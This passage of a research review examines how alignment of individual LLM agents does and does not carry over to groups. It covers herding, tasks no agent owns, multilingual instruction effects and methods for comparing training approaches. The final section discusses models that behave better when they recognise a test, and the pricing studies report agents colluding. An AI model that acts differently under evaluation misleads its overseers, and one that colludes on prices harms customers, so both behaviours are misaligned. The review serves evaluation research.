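### Bad influence and unowned tasks

Agents that all serve the same people can still fail as a group. Their influence on one another is enough to cause this. In work by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of agents got stuck on opinions that their members would not have chosen if the group had started evenly split. Each agent treated the others' answers as a reason for its own, which is often sensible, and no agent had anything to gain from the result.

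A different problem arises when no agent is responsible for a task, as with overall safety in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. Shen and colleagues found that teams tend to drop a requirement when the manager doesn't include it in any agent's part of the work. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as rules against unverified sources. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model's judgement, almost always without such rules. Tomašev and colleagues add that it is hard to trace afterwards who was accountable, which they call the "problem of many hands".

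These failures need different remedies. The ten clients' agents are making no mistake that a safety lead could correct, and a usage fee would not help a team in which nobody checks the finished program.

### Alignment instructions in English and Japanese

If individual alignment reliably added up, a group should behave better as more of its members receive instructions to behave well. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested this directly. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment, and Fukui is a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders.)

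Ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a closed facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the script introduced sexual pressure, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. Fukui varied how many agents, from none to all, had an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people, and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. Each condition was run 15 times in English and 15 in Japanese.

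The outcome measure was a "collective pathology index". Software counted keywords and punctuation to find how much of the conversation was private monologue, sexual content or protective speech. The index adds the standardised scores for the first two and subtracts the third, so higher values are meant to indicate worse behaviour.

| Share of agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
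| 0% | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | +1.00 |

As the number of instructed agents rose from zero to all ten, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese. The Japanese result is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.92. This study was exploratory, according to the methods section, although the abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered.

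A bigger problem is that the index treats private monologue as a sign of withdrawal, although an agent that thinks to itself before refusing may be behaving well. When Fukui extended the experiment to 16 languages, the index rose in eight and fell in eight, and only monologue clearly separated the two sets of languages. In the Japanese groups, the instruction increased protective speech by about 63%. When the script introduced forced intimacy, fully instructed agents refused more often in Japanese (74% of the time) than in English (37%).

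Fukui replies that the protection agents gave one another was empty when they worked in Japanese, since 89% of their protective remarks were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. But the Japanese share was also 89% when no agents were instructed. The reliance on such appeals could explain why the instruction helped less in Japanese, but it doesn't establish that the instruction did harm.

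The experiment also changed prompts rather than training, and all the agents ran on a model that had already been through preference training, so the results are not direct evidence about RLHF or DPO. The instruction was always in English, even when the agents spoke Japanese, and Fukui concedes that this mismatch might explain the reversal. The reversal may also be specific to Llama. In Japanese, the index fell slightly with GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3-Next, though neither change was statistically significant. In English, it fell with all three models, although the drop for Qwen3-Next could be due to chance.

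Even a reliable reversal would not necessarily be a group effect. In Japanese groups where half the agents had the instruction, the instructed agents scored +0.28 on the index and the others −0.71. The instruction may simply have changed how each instructed agent spoke. Running the same script with one instructed agent among nine scripted characters would show whether interaction mattered. For now, the study is a good reason to test safety instructions in every language an agent will use, but it is weak evidence that aligned agents make a group worse.

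### Would a fully aligned agent foresee the problem?

Foresight alone isn't enough to prevent a bad group outcome. Each of the ten clients' agents could know every number in the example and still find that using the server is best for its client. This counts against the objection that an agent that causes such an outcome was never fully aligned, because a fully aligned agent would have anticipated and avoided it.

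Suppose instead that all ten agents care about the total. They have to decide which of them should hold back. If they can't communicate and all reason that the server is too crowded, they all stay away, and the total is 10, half of what the selfish agents achieved. Well-meaning agents that think alike can therefore do worse than selfish ones. If each agent flips a fair coin to decide, the average total is 37.5, which is close to the best result. Mori and Johnson's agents knew both the capacity and the number of players, and still overloaded the resource more often than coin flips would have.

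Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, found signs of the same problem in newer models. Eleven agents, each running on Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Flash-Lite, tried to pick the less popular of two sides. A single Pro agent had a small, noisy advantage, which was gone when Pro agents made up 18% or 27% of the group. At 55%, they did worse than the weaker agents. Predicting where the crowd will go stops helping once most of the crowd makes the same prediction. This was a pilot with one pair of models, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

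Defenders of the objection could define a fully aligned agent as one that cares about everyone affected and coordinates successfully with the others. A group of such agents would do well by definition. But then testing one agent alone could not show that it was fully aligned, so the argument's conclusion would still hold.

### Predicting the group from its members

The third premise is easier to attack. Testers can describe a social situation to a single agent and question it. Baumann and Starnini predicted whole cascades from such answers when they specified how many contacts an agent had and how many of those contacts had shared. The right tests of individual agents can therefore make the premise false, at least for agents that respond only to a few known facts.

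However, accurate predictions of individuals don't always produce accurate predictions of groups. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) used 9,455 records of agents' changing opinions to build simpler models of the agents. Information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts for whole groups on new questions when the researchers pooled the results, but the benefit varied with the conditions. Models that better predicted individual changes did not always better predict the group's average. When a simulation uses its own predictions as inputs, small errors can spread from agent to agent.

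*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026) analysed three experiments in which people searched for rewards alone and in groups. Measurements of people on their own predicted group performance with a correlation of 0.55, accounting for about 30% of the variation. But they did not predict at all who would tend to follow successful members, though this tendency was fairly stable for each person within a group. If agents are similar, testing them alone could reveal how skilled they are but not whom they will copy.

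### Groups that correct their members

Groups can also do better than their members. An agent that gives a wrong answer may change it after reading several correct ones, and one Claude model treated more sepsis patients in a well-organised team than alone. These cases show that groups do not always do worse than their members, but they do not guarantee that aligned individuals will make an aligned group.

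The same willingness to listen can help or harm, depending on what the other members believe. In the earlier jury example, the majority was more reliable than a single agent because each agent was usually right. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time. Developers can't easily remove the harm and keep the benefit, because the methods Hussain and Nielbo tested for resisting wrong majorities generally made models reject correct advice too.

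## Comparing alignment methods by how groups behave

Training that makes agents harder to mislead can also make them harder to correct, so developers choosing between alignment methods need to know how each one affects a whole group. A fair comparison starts with one base model and one set of data, trains the model with method A and with method B, and puts both versions in the same kind of group. Let $Y$ be the outcome, such as the share of problems a group solves, and let $G$ stand for the group's size, network, roles, instructions and other members. The effect of switching from A to B is

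$$\Delta(G) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid B, G] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A, G]$$

The effect depends on $G$, so B can be better in one group and worse in another. The averages should cover many groups and, ideally, several training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce models that behave differently.

"The same data" is harder to define, because the methods learn from different kinds of data. A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, PPO needs new answers during training, and KTO, a related method, needs only a thumbs up or down for each answer. SFT does not use rejected answers. Researchers can give every method the same prompts and judgements and let each use what it can, or give every method the same budget, and these two choices could rank the methods differently. The strength of training also matters, since a model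 trained with a weak penalty may behave differently simply because it has moved further from its starting point.

### What each design isolates

Self-play, which Liu and colleagues used in CoopShift, shows what happens when every agent runs on the same model. Placing one trained agent among fixed partners shows what that agent contributes, which a company needs to know if it controls only one agent in a market. This setup doesn't show what would happen if everyone adopted the same model.

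Mixed groups connect these two designs. Suppose researchers measure how often one agent contributes in a public goods game, depending on how they trained the agent and its partners:

| | Partners trained with A | Partners trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with A | 80% | 60% |
| Agent trained with B | 70% | 30% |

In self-play, switching from alignment method A to method B lowers contributions by 50 points. Replacing only the agent lowers them by 10, and replacing only its partners lowers them by 20. The other 20 points come from the combination, because agents trained with B react especially badly to one another. A developer who tested one new agent among old partners would see only a fifth of the decline that occurs when all the agents are replaced.

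Giving both models the same records of past play, as the CoopShift team also did, removes the feedback between agents. In studies of opinions, Yang's test separates agents' influence on each other from a model's own beliefs.

### Why released models can't settle the question

Most studies compare models that companies have already released, and these differ in much more than their alignment method. Affonso found that Anthropic's more capable models had a cooperation rate 30 percentage points higher than its cheaper ones, and suggests that Anthropic's training caused the difference. But the two sets of models also differed in size and mostly faced different opponents. Affonso also found that neither better capabilities nor the alignment changes developers announced predicted how cooperation would shift from one generation of models to the next.

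Comparisons of released training stages, such as CoopShift, remove some of these differences, but not differences in training data. To isolate the effect of the alignment method, researchers have to train the models themselves.

### Six training methods in the same groups

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) comes closest to comparing alignment methods by how groups behave. The researchers used six methods to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an "intervention agent", which prompts a group's members to slow down and examine their disagreements rather than solving the problem for them. The other members were separate copies of GPT-4o Mini. For each method, the researchers ran 50 ten-turn dialogues on each of two tasks.

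One task was a card puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and a rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. It has to choose the fewest cards needed to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In the other task, three participants used a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks, knowing only that the red one weighed 10 grams.

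GPT-4o generated the training data by playing both an expert adviser and the participants. It rated several possible interventions at each turn, and the best and worst became a pair of preferred and rejected answers. The SFT model learned to imitate the preferred interventions, while behaviour cloning used the expert's side of whole dialogues. PPO and DPO worked as described earlier. Identity preference optimization (IPO) resembles DPO, but trains the model towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of widening it indefinitely.

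The researchers' own method, called FAAF, minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - (\Delta R + \Delta R')\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change in the preferred intervention's log-probability due to training, minus the same change for the rejected one, when the model is given a description of the group's disagreement. $\Delta R'$ is the same quantity without the description. Leaving out $\Delta R'$ turns FAAF into the version of IPO that the researchers tested, so the comparison between these two methods is the cleanest in the study.

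### When partners change what an agent says

Nath and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from standard methods. In an ordinary decision process, an agent's action takes effect exactly as the agent chose it. In a modified-action decision process, something can change the action first. In a conversation, the listeners do this by reinterpreting what the agent says. If the agent makes suggestion $a'$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(a' \mid s)$, and its partners turn $a'$ into action $a$ with probability $C(a \mid s,a')$, the probability that $a$ takes effect is

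$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,C(a \mid s,a')$$

For example, the agent might recommend turning over the 7 without mentioning the 4. Its partners could then turn over A, 7 and 4, which is one card too many.

Suppose that naming the right card is worth 10 points if the partners follow the advice precisely, and asking "What would prove the rule wrong?" is worth 8 points if they think it through. Either suggestion is worth 2 points if they misunderstand it. A method built on the assumption that suggestions take effect unchanged will select naming the card. But if the partners follow that advice only 40% of the time and think the question through 90% of the time, naming the card is worth 5.2 points on average and asking the question is worth 7.4.

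Nath and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and related methods find the best policy only for the process without modifications, where the reward is for the suggestion as the agent made it. If the ratings reflect what partners did with each suggestion, training can take reinterpretation into account. In this study, GPT-4o replied to each suggestion in the role of the participants and rated its effect on their progress, so the data probably contained some of that information. The experiment matters because a method can do well even without a guarantee of finding the best policy.

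### Agreement and correct answers

The researchers tested each agent under ordinary conditions and again with partners told to acknowledge its advice but not act on it in their next move. In the table, agreement is the share of 16 possible statements about the puzzle that the group agreed on, averaged over the dialogue. The last two columns give the number of statements about the blocks that the group agreed on by the end, reduced to account for errors.

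| Method | Puzzles solved, ordinary | Puzzles solved, advice disregarded | Agreement, advice disregarded | Blocks, ordinary | Blocks, advice disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% | 47.4% | 17.9% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 18.1% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 20.1% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 19.2% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
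| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 19.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

A developer who measured only agreement would have chosen DPO, even though groups with the DPO agent were less accurate than groups with the FAAF agent. When partners disregarded advice, DPO groups agreed on the most statements about the puzzle but solved it about ten points less often than FAAF groups. Under ordinary conditions in the weighing task, DPO groups again agreed on the most statements, but on average 16.6% of these were wrong, compared with 7.1% in FAAF groups.

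The evidence is mixed for Nath and colleagues' conclusion that standard methods do worse once partners modify the agent's actions. When partners disregarded advice, the SFT and PPO groups solved fewer puzzles, while the other four groups solved more. A score that gave partial credit fell for all six methods, by 10 points for SFT but by less than 1 for PPO, behaviour cloning and FAAF. The partners can't have ignored the advice completely, because then the training method would have made no difference. Some of the advice probably influenced them in later turns.

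The differences between methods are also less certain than they appear. The paper gives standard errors of about 1 percentage point for the share of puzzles solved. But 50 groups that each succeed or fail would give a standard error of about 7 points, so the calculation must have treated many observations from each dialogue as independent, which they are not. The 24-point difference between FAAF and SFT is probably real, but the 10-point difference between FAAF and DPO could easily be due to chance.

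FAAF's advantage did not extend to the ordinary weighing task, where DPO and behaviour cloning did slightly better. The Llama model had already been through instruction and preference training, so each method added to that earlier training. The comparison did not include the model without the new training or a group without an adviser, so it can't show whether the weaker agents helped their groups at all.

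### Learning from a simulated society

Nath and colleagues trained their agents on single interventions and used groups mainly to test them. Other researchers have used groups in the training itself. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, Stable Alignment, which drew its training data from simulated societies of 100 agents on a grid. One agent answered a controversial question, its neighbours rated and criticised the answer, and the agent revised it. This produced 169,000 training examples.

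A 7-billion-parameter model then learned, in three stages, to prefer highly rated answers to poorly rated ones, to write criticism, and to turn a bad answer into a better one. Human raters scored its answers to questions about helpfulness and harm at an average of 7.35 out of 10, compared with 6.54 for DPO, 6.31 for SFT and 5.69 for a version of RLHF, all trained on data from the same simulations. When the prompt ended with a harmful answer, Stable Alignment's lead over DPO was wider, with scores of 8.23 and 5.83. However, the third training stage had given the model practice at improving on a bad answer in its prompt.

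Each of these tests rated a single model's answers. The society was a source of data, and nobody put the finished models back into a group to see whether they treated one another better.

### Training agents to negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained agents directly on their interactions with each other. Two copies of Qwen3-14B received a dilemma and opposing priorities. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's priority is to protect confidentiality, and the other's is to free the prisoner. The agents had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. A separate model, GPT-4o Mini, decided whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it supported everyone's knowledge, wellbeing and ability to act. Failing to agree scored 0. For each dilemma, the training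 algorithm compared eight negotiations and reinforced what the agent had said in the higher-scoring ones.

The researchers also trained a version for the same goal without negotiation, using single answers to open-ended questions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred one model's resolution of a conflict to another's. The models sampled their answers with some randomness.

| Comparison | Share won by the model named first |
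|---|---|
| Trained on single answers vs. original model | 41.8% |
| Trained by negotiating vs. original model | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiating vs. trained on single answers | 72.8% |

Training on single answers made the model better at the stated goal, according to the judge, but worse at resolving conflicts. This is some of the most direct evidence that training agents to behave well individually can harm what they achieve together. But the two versions of the model also learned from different prompts, and the test resembled the negotiation training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the negotiation itself or the exposure to dilemmas helped.

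Giving failed negotiations a score of zero also rewards agents for agreeing. The negotiation-trained model needed 1.64 rounds on average, versus 2.07 for the original, but a quick agreement may be a premature compromise. Neither agent represented people outside the negotiation, such as the prisoner's family, except through the judge's score.

### Giving agents an explicit utility function

Preference training infers what people want from their choices between answers. A developer can instead decide what an agent should value, write this as a formula, and train the agent on choices that maximise it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o in this way on 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma for each of two agents. The selfish agent's examples maximised its own expected payoff. The moral agent's examples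 maximised

$$u(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,\hat y)$ is the payoff from strategy $x$, given what the agent expects its partner to do, and $\pi(x,x)$ is the payoff if the partner used the same strategy. This expresses Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 0.5, so both parts counted equally.

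Suppose two cooperators get 65 points each, two defectors get 25 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. A selfish agent that expects its partner to cooperate 30% of the time will defect, because it expects 44.5 points from defecting and only 26.5 from cooperating. With the same expectation, the moral agent values cooperating at 45.75 and defecting at 34.75, so it cooperates.

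The training worked only partly. In a version of the game where one player moves first, the selfish agent never cooperated when it moved second. It always cooperated when it moved first, although its stated expectations implied that defecting would earn more. The moral agent cooperated 98% of the time when it moved first. When it moved second, it cooperated 89% of the time if the other player had cooperated and 6% of the time if the other player had defected.

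Lu and colleagues then had the agents set prices as two competing sellers. Two self-interested sellers would charge 1.47 in a single round, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, and another stated that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| Sellers | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
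| Two selfish agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Moral agent facing a selfish one | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Selfish agent facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning reduced collusion. But when two copies of one model played each other, changing the prompt shifted their prices by 0.20 to 0.31, while changing the training and keeping the same prompt shifted them by at most 0.20. With the profit prompt, the moral agent charged more against a selfish agent than against a copy of itself.

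Lu and colleagues regard the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula predicts higher prices. If both sellers charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price, so a seller who asks "what if my rival did the same?" has a reason to charge more. In this market, two sellers who maximised the formula with $\kappa = 0.5$ would charge about 1.71. The fine-tuned model may have learned a general idea of acting morally instead of the intended function. The low prices happened to help customers, even though the formula doesn't include them. With only three runs for each pairing and prompt, the exact prices are uncertain, but the example shows that writing down a utility function doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it in a new setting.

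### Choosing whom to align with

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, let agents choose whose preferences to follow. (This differs from the training games in the survey by Cai and colleagues, where two candidate policies compete to write the preferred answer.) Each agent runs a social media account and divides its weight among groups of people. An agent $m$ with weights $w_m$ receives

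$$u_m = \beta_A\, a \cdot w_m - \beta_I\, w_m^\top C w_m - \beta_D \sum_{j \neq m} w_m \cdot w_j$$

The first term rewards attention and grows with the groups' population shares, $a$. The second penalises inconsistency, using a table $C$ of how differently the groups respond. The third penalises resemblance to other agents. The three $\beta$ values represent the incentives a platform creates.

The effect is easiest to see without the inconsistency term. With $M$ agents and $D$ groups, the only equilibrium in which every agent gives every group some weight is

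$$w_d = \frac{1}{D} + r\left(a_d - \frac{1}{D}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\beta_A}{(M-1)\,\beta_D}$$

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. If $r = 1$, each agent's weights match those shares. If $r = 1.4$, the smallest group's weight falls below 1%, so every agent almost ignores it. Doubling the reward for being different lowers $r$ to 0.7 and raises that group's weight to 17%. A platform could therefore protect a minority's influence by changing incentives, without retraining the models.

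Wang and colleagues calculated equilibria for many combinations of incentives and groups of people with different personality traits. They counted a group as excluded when its weight fell below 5%, which happened in 4.5% of cases with a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 0.5% with the ordinary version. But the models never reasoned about whom to serve and affected the result only through $C$, which the researchers calculated from copies trained on each group's answers.

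The inconsistency penalty also builds in some exclusion. An agent that followed a single group would never contradict itself, yet the formula still penalises it if that group differs from the others. The analysis also focuses on equilibria in which every agent serves every group, although three agents that each served a different group would leave nobody out. No language models interacted in this study, so it shows what certain incentives would imply for ideal players, not what a population of agents would do.

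### Two methods and no overall winner

These studies all measure different things, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose researchers apply methods A and B to the same base model and get these results, using measures from earlier sections:

| Measurement | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in a repeated public goods game | 80% | 60% |
| Pull of the majority, $\beta$ | 2 | 1.2 |
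| Probability of passing on a claim after one of four contacts has | 40% | 25% |
| Probability that an agent fixes a fault nobody was assigned | 25% | 10% |

Method A's groups earn more in the public goods game than method B's. If the pot doubles and each player starts with one unit, A's groups average 1.8 units per player per round and B's groups average 1.6.

Groups trained with method B recover better from a bad initial majority. Suppose every agent leans slightly towards the better of two options, with $h = 0.1$. A group trained with method A stays on the worse option if more than about 60% of its members start there. A large group trained with method B eventually reaches the better option from any start, because $h$ is above the critical leaning, which is 0.05 at $\beta = 1.2$.

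In a network where each agent has four contacts, an agent that passes on a claim leads an average of 1.2 others to pass it on under A and 0.75 under B. A claim can therefore spread from a few agents under A but dies out under B. This makes B better if the claim is false but worse if it is a warning about a real security flaw.

If the agents act independently, at least one agent in a team of eight fixes the fault 90% of the time under A and 57% of the time under B. A developer who wants a software team might therefore choose A, and one who wants agents to relay news might choose B. A developer whose agents set prices as competitors could have reason to avoid A, because agents trained with it are more willing to cooperate.

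Giving each method a point for every measure it wins produces a tie, which hides these differences. Averaging the percentages doesn't fix this, because the result depends on arbitrary choices such as team size. Method A leads on fixing faults by 15 points when researchers score single agents, by 33 for teams of eight, and by 4 for teams of thirty, where at least one agent nearly always acts. The majority pull and the spread of claims also have thresholds, so a small difference in the average could hide a complete change in the outcome.

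Overall scores cause similar problems in tests of single models. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and prompting for adapting models to particular groups of people, in 52 combinations of model and group. SFT made answers less indirect in every combination, while DPO did so in 48%. But SFT reduced the tendency to accept the user's framing in only 6% of combinations, compared with 65% for DPO. Which method scored better depended partly on whether the score considered the direction of these changes or only their size. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) also assesses methods on several qualities, including diversity, generalisation and safety. A comparison of groups of agents needs to report at least as many results separately and state which ones matter for the intended use.

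### What would make a comparison trustworthy

Most controlled comparisons use small models because training a large one in several ways is expensive, so the results may not carry over to the models that companies deploy. In the sepsis experiment, the gap between single agents and teams varied greatly even among Claude models. Researchers who can't afford large models can test small ones of several sizes and check whether the difference between methods grows or shrinks with size.

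Prompts can matter as much as training, as the pricing experiment showed, so a comparison that uses only one prompt may mostly show which method works best with that wording. Testers should write several versions of the instructions, use all of them with every method, and report how much the difference between methods changes from one version to another. They should vary group size, network structure and length of interaction in the same way.

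A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which can distort a comparison between methods. Suppose two models trained by different methods each cooperate 80% of the time when they recognise a test and 50% when they don't. If one recognises 60% of tests and the other 20%, they will cooperate in 68% and 56% of tests, although they would behave identically in ordinary use. Removing famous games and obvious laboratory language from the prompts helps. Testers can also check whether the difference between methods shrinks as the tests become more realistic, and compare the results with records of the agents' real work.

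AI judges can favour a method for reasons unrelated to the group's performance. In Nath and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the training interventions, rated them, and later extracted the groups' agreed statements and solutions from the dialogues. Two students checked 50 pairs of interventions for each task, and agreement was strong for the card puzzle (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect) but weaker for the weighing task (0.58). Anantaprayoon and colleagues separated the roles more carefully, using one model as judge during training and another for the final comparisons. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders and dropped inconsistent verdicts. Even so, two AI judges may both favour answers that sound balanced. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring outcomes that software can calculate directly, such as the prices agents set, the points they contribute or the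 cards they turn over.
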